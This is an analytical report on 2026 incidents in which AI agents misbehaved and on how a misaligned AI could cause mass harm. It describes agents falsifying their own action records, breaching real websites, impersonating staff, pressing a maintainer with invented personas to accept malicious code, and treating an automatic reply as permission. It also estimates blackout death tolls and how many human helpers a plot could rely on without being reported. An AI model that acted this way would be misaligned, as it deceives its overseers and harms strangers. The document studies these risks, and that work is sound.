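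The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries, though all the ones that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. In their written reasoning, the agents almost always said they were trying to deceive the imaginary scorer. They often discussed getting past automated security checks but seldom discussed hiding from people.

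Several experiments required an agent to risk crashing its own run, or to ruin its chance of passing its exercise, so that the others could learn something. Coordinating agents looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed to sacrifice it.

The investigation has important limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, agreed the questions in advance and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important beyond what they note. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material because there was far too much for three people. That model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances,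 which is the most important question for assessing the internet argument.

### Breaches by Claude, a health portal and a maths test

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during its own hacking tests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), another company ran a test environment that was connected to the open internet because of a configuration mistake.

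An agent in that position could attack a real company while believing it was still in the exercise. These breaches are therefore weak evidence of disobedience unless the agents realised whose computers they had entered. They do show that one wrong network setting can let an obedient agent harm strangers.

The Australian case is harder to explain as a test that leaked. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says the agent was conducting research at the time. If so, it hacked the portal to get information, although nobody had asked it to attack anything. OpenAI has also disclosed that its systems interacted inappropriately with US government websites,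 according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

A case involving Google's Gemini 4 Argon became public on 16 November. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of reporting by BleepingComputer, describes an experiment in which the research company Trajectory Labs told agents to get the official answers to problems in a mathematics test called FrontierMath. The problems did not exist, and the company repeatedly instructed the agents never to stop or give up.

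On 20 October about 40 of the agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the test, looking for administrators' passwords and private scoring records. Epoch AI noticed and set up a decoy, along with a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours the decoy received 36,411 requests and the channel received 487 messages. Some agents posed as Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs then moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy and got back to the real one. When direct access was blocked, they tried other routes.

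Nobody had told these agents to break in or impersonate anyone, but the instruction never to give up made such behavior more likely. Epoch AI couldn't independently confirm which model was involved, so the attribution to Gemini depends on Trajectory Labs' account.

These are a small share of the known incidents. By 30 October, Manifold Security, an AI security company, had listed 59 from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* Only 24% of them, about 14, came with a full explanation of the cause. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, so some incidents from autumn 2026 are probably not public yet.

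### AISI's 122 runs on the live internet

A list of incidents can't show how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing happened. In July, AISI accidentally came closer to measuring that rate when it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old cyber range with a new one. The agents had access to the real internet so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

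AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Since Mythos 5 had 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, the shares of runs with at least one such action were

9 ÷ 43 ≈ 21% for Mythos 5, and 1 ÷ 35 ≈ 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their combined 44 runs. These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort.

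That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people will install. It chose a real open-source project and used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent real people messages and files that it intended them or their AI programming tools to run.

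The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was suspicious of another file and opened it in a sealed environment built for that purpose. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The set-up contributed to this behaviour. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible without going beyond the permitted targets. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. OpenAI adds that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not cover how the agents were allowed to use the internet. A human tester would hardly need an instruction not to invent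 people and deceive a stranger, and AISI says it had not been clear before that models with alignment training needed one.

AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and calls the evidence so far mixed. If an agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it would have shown poor judgement more than disobedience.

### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

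AISI used what it had learned from these incidents to design a second study. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, it gave the model hacking tasks, this time in an environment that simulated the internet and the people on it. The hacking filters were off again. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts, which probably made it more likely to try unusual methods.

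GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on a target outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI ran fewer tests on it. In these attacks, the model invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

A higher rate of completed attacks partly reflects greater skill. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 40% of runs. If one succeeds in three quarters of its attempts, it completes an attack in 30% of runs. If the other succeeds in a sixth, it does so in about 7%, although the two disobey equally often. Skill may not explain the whole difference, however, because AISI also reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general more often than the older models.

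According to Help Net Security, AISI then tightened the instructions and limited GPT-6 Astra to a list of local systems. The model still completed a few attacks against targets on the simulated internet. Eastern Eye reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

The newer model also often asked for permission to take forbidden actions, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning stated that a person probably hadn't written the reply. Asking was an improvement, but an automatic reply of this kind is not really consent.

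The study's main weakness is that the model may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation. If so, it may have attacked more freely than it would in reality. After reading the transcripts, AISI concluded only that such behaviour was possible outside a simulation.

OpenAI disputes the impression that GPT-6 Astra is less obedient than GPT-5.6 Sol. It says Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, and cites new tests, including a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its programming tool, Codex. Both findings could be right, because a model may respect limits better in ordinary programming and worse in a difficult hacking task where the proper method has already failed.

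Good behaviour on ordinary tasks would have to be extremely consistent to settle the matter. If a model passed *n* independent tasks without one failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For a perfect record on 54,000 tasks, this gives

3 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 0.000056, or one in 18,000.

At that rate, a company running 30,000 such tasks a day would have about 600 failures a year. Most would be trivial, but somebody would have to find the few that weren't.

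### Misalignment, over-eagerness or a mistake in the set-up

People who accept all these facts still explain them differently, and their explanations lead to different predictions. Some blame the operators, who left networks open or wrote bad instructions. Others think the agents pursued their assigned tasks past limits that a human employee would take for granted. A third explanation is misalignment, meaning that training gave the system an aim its developers did not intend.

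| Explanation | With clear limits and a solvable task | When the agent recognises that its operators would object |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the set-up | The behaviour disappears | The agent stops |
| Over-eagerness | The behaviour becomes rare | The agent asks, or gives up and says so |
| Misalignment | The behaviour continues at some rate | The agent carries on and may hide it |

Mistakes in the set-up clearly made the incidents possible. Anthropic's test environment should not have reached the internet, some of AISI's agents had wrong instructions, and OpenAI's agents were given impossible exercises. A mistake may be most of the explanation for Claude's three breaches, but mistakes can't fully explain the other incidents. GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked after AISI had spelled out the limits, and AISI's five other models did not misbehave under the same conditions, although they may have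 lacked the skill to try.

The case for over-eagerness rests mainly on the agents' motives. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI had also said that its models acted only to solve the evaluation problem. The agents' written reasoning supports this up to a point. Nearly all of them were trying to learn about the scorer, and one leading coordinator lost interest in Hugging Face once its servers seemed to have no connection to the test. AISI also thinks its agents acted as they did to complete the task. GPT-6 Astra's requests for permission fit over-eagerness better than either of the other explanations.

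But the agents at OpenAI had largely stopped doing the task. Their operators wanted to know whether a model could exploit a particular flaw, and a faked pass would have given them a false answer. An over-eager employee who can't finish a job might work all night or borrow a colleague's password, but an employee who forges the results, knowing the boss would object, wants something different from what the boss wants. Over-eagerness also doesn't explain why agents gave up their own chances of passing to help others cheat.

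One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the agents that helped one another may have treated messages from their peers as legitimate instructions. That would explain the behaviour, but it would still be misaligned as defined here, because OpenAI did not want it. OpenAI wrote in August that the models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

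Misalignment in this limited sense is therefore the best description of the Hugging Face attack. Many agents knew they had exceeded their authority, but continued and worked on falsifying the evidence. It is less certain whether AISI's live incident was misalignment, because nobody knows what the agents believed was real. Too little is public about the Medicare case to tell whether it was over-eagerness or misalignment.

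A better answer would require knowing how the models were trained. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If developers rewarded passing scores however the models obtained them, cheating would be predictable, and changing the rewards might reduce it. If the behaviour appeared without that reward, developers would know much less about how to prevent further cases.

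### Whether any agent sought lasting power

None of the three explanations involves a lasting goal of gaining power, which most takeover scenarios assume. An agent with such a goal would try to keep access that no longer helped with its task, avoid being switched off, and hide what it was, especially from people, but no published incident shows this behavior.

The Hugging Face attack partly fits the argument that a system may seek resources whatever its goal is. Two thirds of the sampled agents sought shared equipment or login details, and by 13 July agents had again obtained administrator access to OpenAI's software store, for no purpose that Wijk and colleagues could identify. But the agents sought these resources to pass a test, and some deliberately risked ending their own runs, which a system intent on survival would be unlikely to do. In AISI's live incident, no agent tried to break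 out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

On this evidence, Zador and LeCun were right that intelligence does not bring an urge to dominate. That is less reassuring than they suggested, because agents that showed no such urge still broke into a company to improve a test score.

A system with a lasting goal might avoid writing it down. The agents wrote openly about cheating and about the damage they might do, which makes it less likely that the same text concealed a plan, though Wijk and colleagues admit that their searches could have missed rare or subtle deception. The attack also lasted only a few days, whereas Bostrom's covert preparation would require an AI to follow a secret plan for much longer while seeming cooperative. These agents worked together through a message board that investigators could later read.

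The incidents do strengthen one part of the argument that a misaligned AI with internet access is the greater threat. Karnofsky's scenario depends on many copies working together, and nobody knew whether copies of a real model would do that without being told to. More than 50 did within three hours of the first message, and hundreds more joined over the next few days. They divided up the work, and copies of a second model joined them. When an early coordinator was running out of budget, it passed its notes to a new agent that had the same exercise and much more time, so the project could continue without the agent that had started it.

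## How much physical harm can be done through a network

Breaking into a computer does not by itself hurt anyone. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, reached private databases and code, but nobody was injured. To kill people, an agent has to affect something outside the computer. It could interfere with machinery people depend on, get people to act on its behalf, or help produce a disease.

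### What attacks on machinery have done

Engineers call physical equipment run by computers, such as a power grid or a water plant, a *cyber-physical system*. The most famous attack on one used Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010. The attack showed that code can break machines, but Stuxnet took five years to develop.

The attacks on Ukraine's power grid are closer to what people fear from a misaligned AI. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict, reconstructed them from interviews, leaked documents and technical reports. In May 2014, a hacking group called Sandworm, which investigators link to Russian military intelligence, emailed employees of several energy companies an attachment about Ukraine's railways. Somebody opened it, which let the hackers into the companies' office computers. They needed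 five months to get from there to the systems that control the equipment, and 14 more to learn how to operate it.

On 23 December 2015, hackers remotely disconnected about 30 substations in Ukraine and cut off power to 230,000 people. They flooded the power companies' support lines with calls and, 90 minutes later, tried to wipe the affected computers. Employees switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. The companies had noticed the intrusion months earlier but had done nothing about it.

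A year later, Sandworm attacked a substation near Kyiv with a program that could, in theory, have caused lasting damage by turning off devices that protect the machinery. But the hackers overlooked that the equipment reversed network addresses, so many of their commands never arrived. The late-night outage lasted 75 minutes and cut off as much power as about 600,000 Ukrainian households use.

In 2017, NotPetya did far more damage without attacking any machinery directly. Sandworm hid it in an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program, and it then spread by itself and destroyed the data on every computer it reached. It cost Ukraine about 0.5% of that year's economic output. It also accounted for much of the $14 billion in damage that Dubber and Lazar attribute to NotPetya and WannaCry together.

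| Operation in Ukraine | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Disabled computers days before a presidential election | Within about 20 hours, from backups |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut off 230,000 people | 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Blacked out part of Kyiv | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine, and others in 65 countries | The data was lost for good |
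| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Locked the files of about 200 targets | Reversible |

None of these five operations is known to have killed anyone. This fits the political scientist Thomas Rid's argument in his article "Cyber War Will Not Take Place" that no cyberattack on record was an act of war. For Rid, an act of war has to be potentially lethal, serve as a means to an end and have a political purpose. He classed all politically motivated cyberattacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which are as old as war itself. A Royal Air Force review of his later book of the same title quotes his claim that no cyberattack had yet killed or hurt anyone.

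That claim dates from 2013 and no longer holds. In June 2024, criminals locked the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital later said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. Even so, one death with several causes is a very small toll for decades of attacks.

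Rid also argued that a cyberattack can be violent only indirectly, because code has to work through a machine or a person. This is true, but it doesn't limit how many people an attack could kill, since people can freeze to death if an attack cuts off their heating. Rid's definition of war requires a political purpose, which a misaligned AI might not have. His argument is good evidence that states have found cyberattacks a poor substitute for force, but weaker evidence about the most harm that code could do.

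### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer tried to explain why the record is so modest. Hackers work in secret, through systems that belong to somebody else, and he argued that this forces them to trade off three things:

- **Speed** is the time from the start of an operation until it takes effect.
- **Intensity** combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are.
- **Control** is how far the attackers command the system they have entered, and how well they can predict and limit the effects.

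Improving a cyberattack's speed, intensity or control usually makes the other two worse. The attack on the election commission was quick, but the hackers had no time to find out that the commission kept backups. The grid attacks were more intense and took much longer to prepare, which gave defenders more chances to discover them. NotPetya was fast and enormous, but it escaped its makers' control and hit Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft. The United States then imposed sanctions and indicted six Russian officers. Sandworm regained control with BadRabbit by making it spread manually, but it took twice as long to prepare and reached very few targets.

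The pattern is convincing in these five cases, but the sample is small and one group carried out four of them. Jason Healey objected in Lawfare in 2022 that Maschmeyer's pessimistic view of cyber operations left out several key factors. Maschmeyer replied there that the trade-off is unavoidable because every cyber operation relies on secretly exploiting a system, and that these operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

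### Which limits AI would loosen

All of these attackers were human, there were few of them, and they had reasons to hold back. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, says cyberattacks have stayed small because attackers couldn't predict the effects with confidence, had to work within complicated secrecy rules, and never had enough experts. He argues that AI agents will greatly expand what cyberattacks can achieve, mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

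Some rough arithmetic shows how severe that shortage is. The 2015 attack took 19 months and cut off 230,000 people. Blacking out the United States, with about 340 million people, would take

340,000,000 ÷ 230,000 ≈ 1,480

attacks of that size. At 19 months each, that is more than 2,300 years of work for a group like Sandworm. Attacks on bigger power companies would reduce the total, and much of what the hackers learned at one company would help at the next. But no government has anything like 1,500 such groups, whereas an AI company can already run tens of thousands of agents at once.

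AI would probably speed up attacks more than it would ease the other limits on them. Sandworm spent 14 months learning to operate unfamiliar equipment, and a model given the manuals should need far less time. The best models of December 2026 needed only hours to take over a simulated company network. Some delays would remain, such as waiting for an employee to open an attachment.

Secrecy rules and bureaucracy would not slow a misaligned AI. According to War on the Rocks, US Cyber Command's operations often take weeks or months because of how the organisation is structured, not because the technology requires it.

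Intensity is harder to judge. More copies of an AI could attack more targets at once, but they couldn't make each target easier to damage. If a power station's staff can close a switch by hand, it makes little difference whether a person or an AI opened it. Attacking hundreds of companies at once would also give defenders many chances to notice the attack and warn the rest.

An attacker needs control both to limit the effects of an attack and to command the equipment it wants to damage. A state wants to limit the effects because it fears retaliation and damage to its own companies. A misaligned AI that didn't care whom it hurt could let a program like NotPetya spread as far as possible, but it would still have to command its targets. Near Kyiv, skilled hackers who had prepared for 31 months failed because of the reversed addresses. An AI that couldn't test its program on the real equipment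 could easily make a similar mistake.

Maschmeyer doubts that AI will help attackers much. In *Deception and Detection* (2025), he argued that attackers depend on creative deception, which AI does badly, while defenders depend on recognising patterns, which it does well. He updated the argument in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (April 2026), writing that AI lets attackers do more with less effort but that there was little evidence it let them do anything previously impossible.

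One of his examples was a small group that used Claude and ChatGPT to steal more than 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. The group had to write over 1,000 prompts. A month earlier, human hackers had stolen more than 15 times as much data from the same government without this help. He also noted that the spies who used Claude Code in 2025 relied on well-known tools that a good defender can recognise, and failed against most of their targets.

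Part of Maschmeyer's argument is already out of date. He thought models had inherent difficulty producing anything original, but by December GPT-6 Astra was building its own tools to break into AISI's hardened network. The other part has held up better. GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at evasion, and Hugging Face detected the agents that had broken in. His prediction that small, poorly defended organisations would suffer most also still looks right, and many hospitals and water companies fit that description.

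### How big a blackout would kill a million people

A long power outage is probably the deadliest harm an attack on machinery could cause, because heating, water, hospitals and food supplies all need electricity. Bad weather has caused long outages, but no cyberattack has.

In February 2021, winter storms overwhelmed the power grid in Texas. More than 4.5 million households and businesses went without electricity, heat and water, many for several days, according to CHDS's *2021 Texas Power Crisis*. At least 246 people died, according to EBSCO. Texas officials counted deaths mainly from death certificates and similar records, which can miss people whose heart or lung disease the cold made worse.

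BuzzFeed News therefore compared the number of deaths that week with the number normally expected. Its best estimate was 702 extra deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. Neighbouring states had the same storm without such widespread outages and showed no similar rise, so the blackout probably caused most of the extra deaths. A statistician who had advised on the analysis later gave the Austin radio station KUT (2022) a "very, very preliminary" figure of 814.

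To scale this up, assume that deaths rise in proportion to the number of people without power and the number of days they go without it. The World Socialist Web Site (2021) reports that 69% of Texans lost power that week. Texas had about 29 million residents, so that is about 20 million people. Suppose that each of them was without power for two days on average. The blackout then amounted to 40 million person-days, and

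40,000,000 ÷ 702 ≈ 57,000 person-days per death.

At that rate, a million deaths would require

57,000 × 1,000,000 = 57 billion person-days without power.

The 2015 attack in Ukraine left 230,000 people without power for a quarter of a day, or about 57,500 person-days. At the Texas rate, an outage of that size would cause about one death, so an attack would have to be roughly a million times larger to kill a million people.

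| Who loses power | People | Time until a million deaths at the Texas rate |
|---|---|---|
| As many people as in Texas in 2021 | 20 million | 7.8 years |
| The entire United States | 340 million | 168 days |
| An area with a billion people | 1 billion | 57 days |
| The whole world | 8.2 billion | 7 days |

The inputs are uncertain, but no plausible change to them makes the required blackout small. A blackout of the whole United States would have to last 120 days using BuzzFeed's highest estimate of the deaths, or 276 days using its lowest. If only 12 million Texans lost power for two days, which is roughly what the number of disconnected customers suggests, the national blackout would have to last about 100 days.

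The assumption that people die at a constant rate is more questionable. Texas was unusually cold that week, so a blackout in mild weather would kill fewer people at first. But in a longer blackout, hospitals' generators would run out of fuel, water would stop flowing and pharmacies would run out of insulin. The rest of the country could also send help to Texas, whereas nobody could easily help the entire United States.

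If the death rate began at the Texas level and doubled every week, a national blackout would kill about 42,000 people in the first week, 84,000 in the second and 167,000 in the third. The total would reach 627,000 after four weeks and pass a million during the fifth. The doubling is invented, and people would adapt by moving, sharing generators and rationing fuel. Still, the calculation suggests that a month without power across a large country could be a catastrophe, and that the 168 days in the table may be much too long.

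Attackers would still have to keep the power off for a month. The longer of the two outages in Ukraine lasted six hours, because the equipment still worked and people could operate it by hand. A month-long blackout would probably require wrecking equipment that is slow to replace, such as large transformers, in many places at once. The security company Dragos analysed the 2016 program and thought the program could have caused a few days of outages at several sites, but that using its most destructive technique on a large scale would be very difficult.

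An AI could instead break back into the control systems each time engineers restored them. Engineers could then disconnect those systems from the network and run the grid by hand, as they did in Ukraine. That would be harder on a modern grid with fewer staff and less manual equipment, so automation gradually makes this kind of attack more dangerous.

In 2015 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the University of Cambridge published a less extreme scenario, in which malicious software damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and 93 million people lose power. They estimated the economic loss at $243 billion, and at more than $1 trillion in the worst version. At the Texas death rate, those 93 million people would have to be without power for about 20 months before a million of them died. Even the $243 billion version would pass the financial threshold that Saeri and colleagues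 used for a catastrophe, but it would cause far fewer than a million deaths.

Systems other than electricity also matter, and damage to one can spread to others. Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that a small disruption to a tightly optimised supply chain can set off failures throughout it. The Texas figures include some of these effects, because many people lost water and heating along with their power. They don't include the collapse of food supplies over several months. Nobody has good data on that, since no modern country has gone through it.

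### How well AI persuades people

An AI doesn't need to control machinery if people will do physical work for it. There is now very good evidence that AI systems can change people's minds in text conversations, but much less evidence that they can recruit accomplices.

The best study is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which includes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. For comparison, others had a neutral chat about a non-political topic. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

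The human persuaders were much better than average. Some had won places through a tournament that began with 1,154 people. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics and were paid to research them. All the groups could win bonuses, up to £1,000 for the best of the skilled persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
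|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have said in their place. No individual persuader in the first two experiments scored higher than the AI average. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human.

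AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come mostly from how much it writes. It sent 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters sent 54 words after about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it no longer outperformed the coached debaters. Replies with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

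This explanation makes the result less mysterious, but a misaligned AI could still use the effect, since it would have no reason to write slowly. The explanation counts against the idea that today's models have found an irresistible way to manipulate people, and suggests that AI would be less dominant in a spoken conversation, where it can't deliver 300 words in a second.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, compared with people who had a neutral chat. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

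Most of the effects faded. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Because the effects of persuasion fade, a misaligned AI that wanted a loyal political movement would have to keep talking to its followers. Fading matters much less if the AI needs someone to collect a parcel this afternoon. But participants in the experiments were paid to take part and were asked only for an opinion or a few pence. Someone who gives 20 pence of an unexpected pound to a children's charity may well refuse to break the law for a stranger. The results therefore weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion but don't refute it, because Hackenburg and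 colleagues did not test whether AI can get people to act against their own interests.

AI's other advantage is the number of people it can talk to. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Ten thousand copies of a model could hold that many in 15 minutes, if they could find enough people willing to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues think access to people may be the main limit, since websites and messaging services can block automated accounts, and few strangers will spend 14 minutes on an unsolicited message.

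### People as an AI's hands

Paying people is simpler than persuading them. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers were helping the model, and the job was done on a screen, so this case shows only that a model will lie to a *human intermediary* (someone who does work for an AI because it has paid, persuaded or deceived them) and that the lie can work.

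The AISI agent's attack was far more elaborate and had no human help. The agent invented several people to get malicious code accepted, but one unwilling maintainer was enough to stop that part of the attack. This suggests a problem for any plan that needs many helpers.

Suppose that each helper has a 1% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting what they know. If they act independently, the chance that none of *n* helpers does so is

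0.99^*n*.

If each helper independently had a 1% chance of reporting the plan, the chance that nobody reported it would be about 61% with 50 helpers and less than 1% with 500. A misaligned AI could reduce the risk of being reported by giving each person a harmless-looking part of the job, as drug smugglers and spies do. A single report might also lead nowhere, because the police would learn only about a parcel. But a plan that required hundreds of people to build or move dangerous things would be very hard to keep secret, however persuasive the AI was.

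This favours plans that need very few helpers. In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, the AI deceives only one person, which avoids the problem almost entirely, but that person has to combine materials for a technology that doesn't exist. More realistically, a few people could release a disease, which would then spread without them.

### What the laboratory trial found

Biology matters so much in this debate because a contagious disease spreads from person to person, so a single release could in principle kill millions. A drone attack, by contrast, needs a device for every one or two victims, and a blackout ends when engineers restore the power.

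What AI adds is much less certain. Language models do very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts. But following instructions in a laboratory also takes practical skills, such as keeping samples free of contamination and noticing when cells are unhealthy.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could make up for a lack of that skill. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks with harmless materials. Together, the tasks resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

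The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference.

The rest of the results lean slightly towards AI being useful. People with AI did better at four of the five individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance, and they reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than the other group. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

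The trial was also too small to detect anything but a very large effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people without AI and 40% of those with it to finish. Because so few in either group did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore can't show that AI makes no difference, but its results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists in two months.

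Participants' opinions explain some of this. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show someone how to move their hands. Models often gave wrong answers when a task required analysing genetic sequences, and beginners couldn't tell. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

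Most participants worked with models from before August 2025, which were far weaker than those of late 2026. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems designed for biology that make fewer errors with sequences, and warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Better models would reduce wrong answers more readily than mistakes in lab technique, though a model that can watch beginners through a camera and correct them as they work might reduce those mistakes too.

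The trial is only indirect evidence about misaligned AI, because it tested whether AI can help a willing beginner, which is closer to the danger of a terrorist with a chatbot. A misaligned AI with money would have no reason to choose beginners. It could try to hire trained people or order work from commercial laboratories, and its obstacles would then be suspicious staff, checks on orders and the need for secrecy. However, the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

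The worst scenarios depend on inventing something worse than what exists in nature, which is different from helping someone repeat known work. A beginner's success in a laboratory is very little evidence about whether such inventions are likely. Chin wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet credibly claimed that AI models were suggesting unknown routes to biological weapons.

### Ranking the three routes

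The evidence is strongest for attacks on machinery. Hackers have cut off electricity, destroyed data and broken equipment through computer networks, and AI can already do a growing part of that work. The evidence for persuasion is the next strongest. Large experiments show that AI is more persuasive than experts, but there are only scattered cases in which an AI got a stranger to do something useful for it. The evidence is weakest for biology, where the trial found no clear benefit from the models it tested.

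Ranked by worst case, the order is different, and disease comes first. A disease could kill far more than a million people without anyone having to keep attacking. An attack on machinery could kill a million only if it blacked out a very large area for weeks or months, which no hacker has come close to doing. Human helpers would make either attack easier, but how many people they could kill depends entirely on what the AI asks them to do.

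An industrial country at war could already obtain the eight million or so small drones that might kill a million people, but nobody has yet caused a month-long national blackout with software or a pandemic with an AI's help.

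## Which danger is easier to stop, repair and regulate

Neither a mass killing by drones nor an AI takeover has happened, so people can still try to prevent both. If prevention failed, the drones would run out of fuel and explosives, but an AI that had copied itself widely could keep going until somebody removed it from every computer it ran on.

### Ending an attack

An attack with autonomous weapons ends when the attackers run out of devices or fuel, or when their leaders stop ordering launches. Even its owner can't call back a drone without a radio, but a small one flies for only about 15 minutes. The designs and factories remain, so the same government could attack again a year later. But factories are large, and an enemy or a new government can find and close them.

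Partial success is also worth more against drones. Defenders who stop 99% of them prevent roughly 99% of the deaths. Deleting 99% of a self-copying AI achieves much less, because the remaining 1% can multiply again. Suppose that there are 1,000 copies and that searchers find each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that a single search finds them all is

*q*^1000.

For this to reach 90%, *q* must be about 0.9999, so the searchers can afford to miss only one copy in roughly 9,500.

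Repeated searches make the task easier. If each search finds 90% of the remaining copies and no new ones appear, three searches reduce 1,000 copies to one. But the copies that the first search misses are probably the best hidden, so later searches would find a smaller share.

### Drastic measures and their price

Michael Vermeer wrote a RAND report in 2025 on what governments could do if a rogue AI had spread around the world. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) mentions two of the measures Vermeer's report explores. Governments could set off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which disrupt electronics on the ground, or shut down the internet worldwide. Barnett warns that even these measures might not be enough, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

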